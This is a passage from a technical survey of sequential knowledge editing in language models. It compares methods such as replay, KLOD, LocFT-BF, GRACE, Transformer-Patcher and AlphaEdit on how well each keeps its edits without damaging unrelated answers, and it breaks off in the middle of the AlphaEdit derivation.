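$$R_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid u_j)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid u_j)\big)$$

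The parameters can change by any amount, provided the probabilities for the stored inputs stay close to those of the reference model. The method needs the stored inputs and either the reference model or its saved probabilities, but no correct answers, so it also preserves the reference model's mistakes. It protects answers to other inputs only indirectly, and it doesn't protect earlier edits unless they are among the stored inputs and the reference model already includes them. Using the previous model as the reference allows the same gradual drift as before.

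Replay trains on a set $M$ of stored examples together with the edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{(x',y')\in M} \mathcal{L}(x', y')$$

Replay requires keeping both inputs and answers for as long as editing continues, but it can repair damage. If an earlier edit has already reversed an upstream answer, replay can teach the model the right answer again, while a penalty measured from the previous model would preserve the wrong one.

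Random replay mostly replays examples the model would not have forgotten. Each of Jin and Ren's corrections made the model forget at most a tenth of upstream examples, so a random batch of eight would contain fewer than one forgotten example on average. They compared random replay with replaying the examples chosen by their similarity-based forecast. The table shows the share of upstream accuracy lost after a sequence of corrections.

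| Replayed examples | BART0, all layers | FLAN-T5 Large, all layers | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Random | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Forecast to be forgotten | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Actually forgotten | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Choosing better examples did not reduce edit success, which on BART0 was 90.4% without replay and 91.7% with replay guided by the forecast. Jin and Ren trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on the replayed examples, so their method is partly an output penalty. In their second paper, selecting examples by gradient similarity was no better than selecting at random, which is consistent with the near-zero correlations. Selecting them by patterns in past forgetting reduced the damage significantly in most tests.

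### How far editing moves the weights

Locate-then-edit methods can also change the weights more than the edit requires. In an early study of this, *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much ROME changed the edited weights of GPT-2 XL.

| Edits | Total absolute change | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
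|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits changed the weights seven times as much as one edit did. If the changes had been independent and equally large, the total would have grown only about fourfold, so either the edits partly reinforced each other or the later ones were larger. General abilities declined as edits accumulated, and Gu and colleagues conclude that excessive changes to the weights make the model overfit the edited facts. These figures alone can't establish that the model overfit, because more edits would change the weights more either way.

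Their remedy, RECT, provides better evidence. For each weight $W_{ij}$ and proposed change $\Delta W_{ij}$, it calculates the relative change

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

and then applies only the changes with the largest values of $\delta_{ij}$, setting the rest to zero. Applying the top 40% preserved more than 94% of edit success and generalisation, and the edited model did better on most general tasks than with the full change. Much of the original change was therefore unnecessary for the edit.

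However, RECT removes the smallest relative changes, so its success doesn't show that the largest ones do the harm. Gu and colleagues tested its effect on general tasks over only 20 edits and still found problems with sentiment analysis. RECT also trims the changes from each edit separately without limiting their total, which may be why later studies found that models edited with it eventually collapse.

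### Training past the point of success

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so training continues to strengthen an answer that the model already gives. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* that this affects some tokens more than others. If the target is "Donald Trump", the model already gives "Trump" a very high probability after "Donald", so it has overfitted "Trump" by the time it learns "Donald".

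When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, its loss on rewordings of the edit kept falling, but its loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact fell at first and then rose well above its starting value.

Their method, OVERTONE, changes what the model learns to predict for each token. Let $\delta$ give the correct token a probability of 1, let $\pi_\theta$ be the model's current prediction, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{flt}}$ be the same prediction with unlikely tokens removed. The new target and loss are

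$$\pi_{\mathrm{tar}} = \lambda\,\delta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{flt}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\; \epsilon\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the correct token. Training on a token stops once the divergence is below $\epsilon$. If the mixture would not make the correct token the most probable, the method uses $\delta$ alone.

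The table shows results, in per cent, for single zsRE edits made to Llama 2 with LoRA. Portability is the score for questions that depend on the edited fact.

| Training | Edit success | Rewordings | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| OVERTONE | 100.0 | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
| OVERTONE without the stopping rule | 100.0 | 99.8 | 26.6 | 41.1 |
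| OVERTONE without removing unlikely tokens | 100.0 | 83.9 | 58.2 | 90.4 |

Most of the improvement disappears without the stopping rule, and a short calculation explains why. If the method doesn't remove unlikely tokens, $\pi_{\mathrm{flt}}$ equals $\pi_\theta$, and the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\pi_\theta - \pi_{\mathrm{tar}} = \pi_\theta - \lambda\,\delta - (1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta = \lambda\,(\pi_\theta - \delta)$$

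This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. Mixing in the model's own prediction makes the steps smaller but doesn't change their direction. The version in the last row is therefore close to ordinary training that stops separately for each token. It has the highest locality of the four, but stopping early also gives it the lowest score on rewordings.

### The probabilities of the other answers

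Stopping training in time controls how probable the target becomes, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.90, "tennis" 0.06 and "baseball" 0.04, and an edit raises "baseball" to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 could stay mostly with "basketball" or go mostly to "tennis", and the cross-entropy would be the same. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *KLOD* that these uncontrolled shifts build up over many edits and damage unrelated answers.

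KLOD's loss has three parts. The first trains the target token only until its probability $p$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{odds}} = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The second leaves out the target token, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the resulting distribution $q_\theta$ with that of the model before editing, $q_{\theta_0}$:

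$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nt}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\theta_0}\,\|\,q_\theta\big)$$

In the example, this is zero if "basketball" and "tennis" keep their ratio of 15 to 1, and about 2.3 if "tennis" gets 0.14 of the remaining 0.15 probability. The third part is an ordinary KL penalty on the model's predictions at each prompt position before the answer begins. KLOD needs no upstream data, only the edits and the original model's predictions on them.

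Jeong and colleagues trained one matrix of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 CounterFact edits together. All scores are percentages, and the first three were measured with teacher forcing. The general abilities score is the average of five benchmarks, and the unedited model averages 62.1.

| Training | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
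| OVERTONE | 99.8 | 58.1 | 1.8 | 42.5 |
| KLOD, threshold only | 99.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| KLOD without the penalty on other answers | 99.7 | 52.7 | 9.2 | 60.8 |
| KLOD without the penalty on the prompt | 99.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

With this many edits, stopping early no longer protects unrelated answers. Both OVERTONE and KLOD's threshold used alone leave locality about as low as cross-entropy does. Either penalty restores general abilities almost completely, but most of the gain in locality comes from the penalty on other answers. Adding that penalty to the threshold helped most where the original model gave the target the lowest probability. It raised locality by 46 points in the quarter of edits with the least probable targets and by 33 points in the quarter with the most probable. On zsRE, where targets start out more probable, the two penalties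 contributed about equally, and KLOD raised locality from 51.2% to 86.5%.

With the threshold set close to 1, KLOD scored 62.4% on rewordings and 19.5% on locality, both higher than with cross-entropy, so its lower score on rewordings at another setting doesn't show that it simply makes weaker edits. The measured drift also supports Jeong and colleagues' explanation. At the answers to unrelated questions, the divergence from the original model was 10.1 after cross-entropy training and 1.1 after KLOD. KLOD's penalties use only the edited prompts, so the protection must have reached the other questions through the shared parameters, just as the damage does.

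Even with KLOD, the edited Llama 3 changed more than half of its answers about neighbouring subjects, possibly because $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nt}}$ weights each token by its original probability, so changes to improbable tokens barely affect it. In Jin and Ren's example, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by more than 3, and part of that change reversed the answer about losing weight. The divergence calculated from the four tokens they list for the research question is only about 0.08, less than the 0.15 that KLOD left on edited prompts after 3,000 edits. A penalty of this size might therefore not have prevented the reversal.

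## Whether fine-tuning or the training procedure is at fault

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning's poor record in model editing may come from the order in which researchers train on the edits. Their experiments support this well for retention of the edits, but less well for retention of the model's original knowledge, which also depends on which parameters the training changes.

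### The argument

The argument rests on four premises:

- Editing studies train on one edit until the model has memorised it, then move on and never return to it.
- Later edits therefore overwrite earlier ones.
- Updates calculated from a single example are erratic, which harms the model's general abilities.
- Nothing in the task requires this procedure, because real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time.

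Yang and colleagues base the first premise on the code of existing fine-tuning editors, whose procedure they call depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It makes several passes, or epochs, through the whole dataset and usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples.

If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for edit $i$, one-by-one training solves a separate problem for each edit, starting from the parameters the previous edit left behind. Epoch-based training instead looks for one set of parameters that suits all $n$ edits:

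$$\text{one by one: } \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) \text{ for } i = 1, 2, \dots, n \qquad\quad \text{epochs: } \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

In the one-by-one version, nothing stops $\mathcal{L}_1$ from rising again while the model learns edit 2.

### What changes when training returns to the edits

To test the effect of the order alone, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each procedure, using one example per update in both. The models generated their answers without teacher forcing, which would have inflated the scores. The table shows selected results for two methods. FT-M trains on the whole target answer, and AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that gives more of its added parameters to the most important matrices. Each cell shows the percentage for one-by-one training, then for epochs. General ability is an average over five benchmarks, including MMLU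 and GSM8K.

| Method, model and dataset | Edit success | Rewordings | General ability | Unedited ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| FT-M, Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 80.0 → 99.9 | 52.6 → 75.1 | 29.9 → 30.9 | 57.3 |
| FT-M, Mistral 7B, zsRE | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA, Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
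| AdaLoRA, Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 8.4 → 96.3 | 6.1 → 44.1 | 49.9 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| AdaLoRA, Qwen2.5 7B, zsRE | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |

Edit success rose sharply in all 12 combinations of these two methods with three models and two datasets. General ability fell in three of the 12, all of which are in the table. Two other fine-tuning methods learned almost nothing with either procedure: FT-L, which trains only on the last token of the target, and RoseLoRA, which trains very few parameters. Yang and colleagues overstate these results when they write that epochs improve performance across all methods.

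They also checked whether overwriting was the cause. They divided the 1,000 zsRE edits at random into five groups and trained FT-M on one group after another. At the end, success was 51% for the earliest group, then 71%, 76%, 86% and 96% for the latest. Because the groups were random, the early edits are unlikely to have been harder. After five epochs of the other procedure, success was between 97% and 99% for every group.

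A model that takes images shows a similar loss. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MINED*, fine-tuned the language part of LLaVA-v1.5 on facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. When they restored the original weights after each edit, the average score was 97.2%. When they let the edits accumulate and tested them all at the end, it was 54.0%. The model could learn the edits, so most of the failure came after it had learned them.

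Forgetting varied widely by question type. On questions with an implicit date ("when Jeff Bezos served as CEO of Amazon"), the score fell from 96.2% to 9.3%. On questions about impossible dates, which the model should decline to answer, the score stayed at 99% to 100%. Those edits all teach much the same response, so training on later ones probably reinforced the earlier ones.

### Why epochs do not protect old knowledge

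When trained in epochs, FT-M kept almost every edit on Llama 3, but the model's general ability score was 39.3%, far below the original 57.3%. Yang and colleagues then trained on small batches instead of single examples. Larger batches improved general ability substantially for FT-M and modestly for AdaLoRA, but scores on reworded prompts fell slightly for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA.

They attribute the gain to steadier gradients, but larger batches also mean fewer updates. Five epochs over 1,000 edits take 5,000 updates with single examples and 160 with batches of 32. Part of the gain could therefore come from making fewer updates. A test with the same number of updates at each batch size would separate the two explanations.

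The choice of which parameters to train also matters. Yang and colleagues tried five sets of parameters in each of Llama 3's 32 layers and found that almost any of the 160 locations gave near-perfect edit success. Training larger parts of a layer worked better on reworded prompts, while training a single MLP matrix preserved general ability better. Their resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains in epochs with small batches and updates one chosen location, either a single matrix (in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) or a whole layer (in Mistral).

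A comparison with full fine-tuning shows how much the location contributes. Both methods in the next table used epochs, the same software library and 3,000 zsRE edits.

| Model | Parameters trained | Edit success | Rewordings | General ability | Unedited ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | All | 98.5% | 87.6% | 40.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | One location | 95.1% | 79.1% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
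| Mistral 7B | All | 96.4% | 87.4% | 16.1% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B | One location | 95.0% | 71.4% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | 99.2% | 84.7% | 59.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | One location | 98.8% | 75.7% | 60.8% | 58.5% |

On Llama 3 and Mistral, full fine-tuning did great damage even with the recommended procedure, so one-by-one training can't be the only cause of lost knowledge. Yang and colleagues call the damage severe overfitting, but full fine-tuning also had the best scores on rewordings of the edits, so the model had learned the edits in a way that harmed other abilities without overfitting their wording.

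The replay baseline in *Aging with GRACE*, which also retrained on all past edits, had shown the same pattern on zsRE, keeping nearly every edit but losing most of its upstream score.

### From 3,000 to 100,000 edits

With 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF had at least 98.8% edit success on all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. On average, its edit success was 33.7 points higher than the best competing editor's. Yang and colleagues chose where to fine-tune partly by scores on three of the five benchmarks they later used to measure general ability, which may have slightly helped the method on those benchmarks.

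Qwen2.5 still overfitted somewhat despite high edit success. On CounterFact, it gave the target answer to 99.7% of the edited prompts but only 11.8% of the same prompts with unrelated text in front. When Yang and colleagues trained on five extra versions of each prompt, with random text in front, the second figure rose to 44.9%. These extra versions resemble the altered test prompts, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would answer reworded questions better.

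The largest tests used 100,000 zsRE edits. On Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 7B, LocFT-BF kept edit success nearly perfect and preserved general ability, though scores on rewordings declined. Two competing editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, lost general ability rapidly beyond 20,000 edits. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LocFT-BF scored 99.8% on edit success and 57.6% on rewordings, and general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

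None of these tests measures locality. Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead, arguing that benchmarks assess unrelated knowledge more directly. But a model can score well on benchmarks and still have damage to neighbouring facts. LocFT-BF uses ordinary cross-entropy, which left almost no locality in Jeong and colleagues' experiment, so researchers still need to test how LocFT-BF affects those facts.

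### Is it still a stream of edits?

One objection is that epoch-based training makes the task easier. The paper describes its largest test as 100,000 sequential edits, but a method that shuffles all the edits and passes through them repeatedly must have them all from the start, so the edits are a batch. Making each correction before the next one is available is harder.

Yang and colleagues reply that the method can be adapted. If corrections are urgent, a developer can add each one to the stored edits and fine-tune again on the whole collection. If some delay is acceptable, the developer can collect several corrections and train on them together. They consider both options practical because fine-tuning is fast.

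Whether retraining after every edit is practical depends on the length of the stream. If training takes $c$ seconds per stored edit, the total for $n$ edits is

$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

LocFT-BF took about 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama 3. At that rate, retraining on all the edits so far after each new one would take about 38 hours in total for 1,000 edits and about 43 years for 100,000. Retraining only after every 1,000 new edits would reduce the 43 years to 16 days, or to about two days with a faster implementation in the paper that took 0.04 seconds per edit. Buffering edits in this way therefore suits large streams, but only when users can wait for their edits to take effect.

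Retraining also requires storing every edit and deleting it once a later edit replaces it, because shuffling the training data removes the order that would show which of two contradictory edits is current.

Buffering would take less compute if it trained only on each new group of edits. This would prevent edits from overwriting others in the same group, but not those in earlier groups. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure of this kind on a very large scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*.

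### WikiBigEdit: half a million real changes

Thede and colleagues' dataset, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions about facts added or changed in the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024. The questions are split by date into eight groups of 27,000 to 122,000. They trained LoRA for ten epochs on one group before moving on to the next, so the procedure was epoch-based within each group but took the groups one by one.

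LoRA learned well for about the first 100,000 edits, roughly the first three groups. Accuracy then declined steadily to or below its pre-edit level, with the largest problems in locality and questions that combine two facts. Running epochs within each group had evidently only delayed the forgetting.

Thede and colleagues reduced the decline without returning to old questions. After training on each group, they merged the old and new adapters by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with a weight of 0.25. The merged model learned less at first, but it overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 edits and forgot very little. Training on new groups sometimes improved answers to questions from earlier groups.

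The specialised editors did worse. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits to Llama 2, and WISE fell back to about the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Thede and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning matches or beats editors at this scale. But LoRA received tens of thousands of edits at a time, while the editors seem to have received theirs in a long sequence. MEMIT was designed to write thousands of facts together, so the comparison partly repeats the problem that Yang and colleagues describe, but this time it favours fine-tuning.

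Retrieval did best overall. It leaves the model unchanged, stores the new questions and answers, and adds the two closest matches to the prompt. Across five models, it answered 95% to 99% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 41% to 50% before the edits. Answering took up to twice as long. On questions that combine two edited facts, Llama 3 improved from 44.3% to just 49.7%, largely because the search found both facts only 10% of the time. Older edits also became harder to find with reworded questions as more edits were stored.

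### Getting the batch result one edit at a time

For locate-then-edit methods, a stream can give the same result as a batch without any return to earlier edits. Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the objective that MEMIT uses for a batch. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix, $K_0$ the keys to protect, $k_i$ the key for edit $i$ and $r_i$ the change the edit requires in that key's original value. The best total change $\Delta_n$ after $n$ edits is

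$$\Delta_n = B_n A_n^{-1}, \qquad A_n = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top}, \qquad B_n = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the new facts against the old ones. The size of $A_n$ and $B_n$ does not depend on the number of edits, and a new edit just adds one term to each. Rearranged as a step from one edit to the next, the formula becomes

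$$\Delta_{n+1} = \Delta_n + \lambda_1\big(r_{n+1} - \Delta_n k_{n+1}\big)\,k_{n+1}^{\top}A_{n+1}^{-1}$$

The update corrects for $\Delta_n k_{n+1}$, the shift that earlier edits have already caused in the value for the new key. The usual sequential version of AlphaEdit accounts for earlier keys through $A_{n+1}$ but leaves out this correction. The usual sequential version of MEMIT leaves out both the earlier keys and the correction.

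In fine-tuning, the gradient for each edit changes as the network's parameters change, so a fixed pair of sums can't replace the old examples. Yang and colleagues therefore have to return to those examples.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how large the edited matrix can become. Its norm, a measure of overall size, can grow in proportion to the number of edits with MEMIT's usual update, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number when the update includes earlier keys. With the batch-equivalent update, the norm stays below a fixed limit. These limits assume that the keys and required changes stay bounded. When a sequential version of MEMIT broke down after about 6,000 edits, the matrix's norm grew explosively, which the logarithmic limit would not allow. Liu and colleagues explain that the keys and required changes can grow along with the weights, so the theory explains the slow drift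 better than the final collapse.

The next table shows scores for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3 8B, with edits applied one at a time.

| Dataset | Edits | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

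The model kept most of its edits and most of its general ability, but CounterFact locality had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. The paper defines locality as keeping the original output, so about nine in ten unrelated answers had changed. Matching the batch prevents the extra damage from sequential editing, but not any damage from the batch itself.

The equivalence is exact only if the keys and required changes stay fixed and the edited layers don't affect each other. MEMIT normally edits several layers, and changes to the early ones alter the keys of the later ones. Rounding errors can also accumulate.

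*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) attributes the declining performance of locate-then-edit methods to optimising internal activations too far for each edit and to continuous growth in the norm of the edited matrices. Stopping each optimisation early and limiting the norm allowed these methods to reach 10,000 edits and reduced editing time by 42% to 61%.

### When early edits help later ones

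RLEdit and UltraEdit never return to old edits either, but they keep running statistics about them. *More Edits, More Stable* calls this lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor collects the input to the edited layer and the gradient at its output in one vector $z$. It then rescales each entry by the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of all such vectors so far:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\big(\bar{z}_t - m_{t-1}\big), \qquad \tilde{z} = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

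Here $n_t$ is the number of edits in the current group (usually 100), $\bar{z}_t$ is their mean, and $N_t$ is the total number of edits so far. Subtracting the mean removes the direction that all edits share, so that the updates for different facts interfere less.

With this method, early edits can make later ones more successful. When the experimenters applied the second half of a 20,000-edit stream to Llama 3, those edits worked better after the first half than on their own. The paper attributes this to more accurate estimates of $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ as edits accumulate. A test of its own editor, StableEdit, supports this explanation by showing that the benefit doesn't come from the content of the early edits. StableEdit makes a few warm-up edits before the stream begins, and replacing them with unrelated medical facts changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

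Removing normalisation seems to have made StableEdit's updates so small that the model learned nothing, although the paper describes the result as a dramatic collapse. On Mistral 7B, StableEdit scored 78.9% on 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits with normalisation and 39.13% without it. The unedited model scored 39.14%, and its other scores also nearly matched those of the model edited without normalisation. To test whether normalisation also prevents forgetting, the experimenters would have to enlarge the unnormalised updates until the edits worked.

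UltraEdit's results show how hard it is to compare these remedies across papers. On Llama 3 and zsRE, *More Edits, More Stable* reports 90.1% edit success for it after 20,000 edits, while Yang and colleagues report 34.9% after 3,000. The unedited model already scores 36.8% in the first paper, which suggests that the paper used teacher forcing and gave credit for matching tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues had the model write its own answers. The fine-tuning baseline in *More Edits, More Stable* scored 18.5%, below the unedited model. The paper cites the same source for this baseline as for FT-L, which learned almost nothing even when trained in epochs, so the baseline's low score is not evidence against LocFT-BF.

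## Editors built to protect old knowledge and what they give up

A good editor would score well on edit success, generalisation, edit retention and upstream retention at once. Plain fine-tuning rarely does, and even with better training, as in LocFT-BF, an edit can still change other answers that depend on the same parameters. Several editors therefore limit what an edit can affect. GRACE applies a stored edit only to inputs close to the edited one. Transformer-Patcher trains each correction to stay inactive on other inputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights only in directions that existing knowledge hardly depends on.

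### GRACE: edits with a radius

GRACE adds a table to one layer and never changes the model's weights. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation (a vector of numbers) that the edited input produced just before that layer, and the value replaces the layer's output. To make an edit, *Aging with GRACE* trains the value for 100 steps so that the remaining layers turn it into the target answer.

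When a new input arrives with activation $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ and compares the distance with that entry's radius $\epsilon_i$:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i \rVert < \epsilon_i \\ f^l(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the stored value and $f^l$ the original layer. Each edit changes the table in one of three ways, depending on its distance $d$ from the nearest key and on the starting radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{init}}$:

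- If $d$ is greater than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\mathrm{init}}$, or the table is empty, GRACE adds a new entry.
- If $d$ is smaller and the answers match, it expands the existing entry's radius by $\epsilon_{\mathrm{init}}$. (The paper's text instead describes expanding it to cover the new input.)
- If $d$ is smaller and the answers differ, it splits the space by adding an entry and giving both entries a radius of $d/2$.

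Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, but suppose they were points on a line and the starting radius were 1.

| Edit | Position | Operation | Table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan plays the sport of": baseball | 0 | Add | Baseball at 0, radius 1 |
| "What is Michael Jordan's sport?": baseball | 1.5 | Expand | Baseball at 0, radius 2 |
| "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of": tennis | 2.4 | Split | Baseball at 0, radius 1.2; tennis at 2.4, radius 1.2 |

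After the split, the reworded question about Jordan is outside the baseball entry's radius but only 0.9 from the tennis key, so the model now answers "tennis". An edit that expands an existing entry gets no key of its own, so GRACE can forget it without any change to the weights.

This doesn't seem to happen often. After 1,000 zsRE edits to the small T5 model, GRACE scored 0.96 on the edits and 0.69 on upstream data, compared with 0.72 upstream for the unedited model. The edits covered 200 facts in five wordings each but needed only 137 entries, so some entries must have covered several facts with the same answer. The corrected biographies could rarely share entries because each target was a different sentence, and 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries. A model edited with GRACE took 1.32 times as long to answer, but this slowdown did not increase as the table grew.

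*Aging with GRACE* also varied the starting radius and the edited layer over 3,000 zsRE edits, with some rewordings held out for testing. A small radius preserved upstream accuracy best, but most edits needed their own entry, and the edits carried over to fewer of the held-out rewordings. A larger radius improved results on the rewordings but interfered more with upstream answers.

The choice of layer mattered too. In the second and fourth blocks of the model, GRACE scored well on upstream data, edits and rewordings, whether the radius was small or large. In the sixth block, it did not generalise at all and retained edits poorly. The paper suggests that some layers give rewordings of a question similar activations while others do not, and a radius is useful only in layers that do.

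### The same editor on a larger model

Fang and colleagues compared GRACE with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. They measured locality as accuracy on random questions for zsRE and on neighbouring subjects for CounterFact.

| Dataset and editor | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, unedited | 37.0% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| zsRE, GRACE | 93.6% | 1.0% | 31.9% |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.5% | 91.1% | 32.6% |
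| CounterFact, unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| CounterFact, GRACE | 96.7% | 50.1% | 72.2% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

GRACE scored 1.0% on zsRE rewordings. Unless the scoring differed, its stored values must have taken effect on most of the rewordings and produced the wrong words. If the radii had been too small to cover the rewordings, the original model would have answered them and the score should have stayed near 36%.

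On CounterFact, GRACE's stored entries also take effect where they shouldn't. Scores on neighbouring subjects fall by 17 points, and since GRACE doesn't change the model's weights, the fall must come from stored values replacing the model's own output. The random questions on zsRE showed no such interference.

### Transformer-Patcher: neurons that stay silent

Transformer-Patcher, the editor of Huang and colleagues, also keeps the original parameters. For each mistake, it adds a neuron to the last MLP. A classifier needs one neuron per edit, and a text generator needs one for each wrong token. If $q$ is the input to that MLP, the new output is

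$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{new}}(q) = \mathrm{MLP}(q) + a\,v, \qquad a = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k + b)$$

where the key $k$, bias $b$ and value $v$ are trained and $\mathrm{Act}$ is the activation function. With the GELU function, an input that gives $q \cdot k + b = 5$ adds about $5v$ to the output. An input that gives $-3$ adds about $-0.004v$, which is almost nothing.

Training has to make the neuron respond to the mistake but not to other inputs, so the loss combines three parts:

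$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$$

The first part of the loss trains the model to give the target answer. The second, $\exp(-q_e \cdot k - b)$, pushes up the neuron's response to the edited input $q_e$. The third, the memory loss, uses 40,000 stored inputs from other examples. It selects the inputs that the neuron responds to most strongly and penalises responses above a threshold (−3 for GELU). It also requires the response to the edited input to exceed the responses to these stored inputs by a margin.

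Huang and colleagues then removed or replaced the memory loss. The table shows the results for streams of about 139 zsRE edits.

| Version | Edit success | Rewordings | Edit retention | Training Retain Rate | Test Retain Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Without the margin | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| KL penalty instead of memory loss | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.481 | 0.710 |
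| No memory loss | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0.154 |

When Transformer-Patcher was trained without its memory loss term, the model lost 93% of its original accuracy on training data, though no original parameter had changed, because the new neurons responded to almost any input. Each new neuron also interfered with earlier corrections, which explains the fall in edit retention. The score on rewordings rose from 0.82 to 0.94, because a neuron that responds to most inputs also responds to rewordings. Transformer-Patcher therefore gives up roughly 12 points on rewordings to protect old knowledge.

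Reducing the memory from 40,000 stored inputs to 5,000 only slightly lowered retention and slightly raised the score on rewordings.

Over the long zsRE stream, the added neurons enlarged the model by 4.5%. Edit retention stayed high, but the Training Retain Rate fell to 0.912 and the Test Retain Rate to 0.948, slightly below fine-tuning with an output penalty, which had lost most of its edits. The decline may come from small unwanted responses adding up across thousands of neurons. Huang and colleagues suggest using the neurons for immediate fixes, then periodically fine-tuning the original model on all accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.

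### AlphaEdit: changes in unused directions

AlphaEdit changes the same matrices as MEMIT and adds nothing to the model. It tries to prevent any errors on old facts, rather than balancing old facts against new ones as MEMIT does.

Let $K_0$ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the knowledge to protect, and $W$ the matrix to edit. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

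and every protected key still gets its old value. To find such changes, Fang and colleagues first decompose

$$K_0K_0^{\top} = U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

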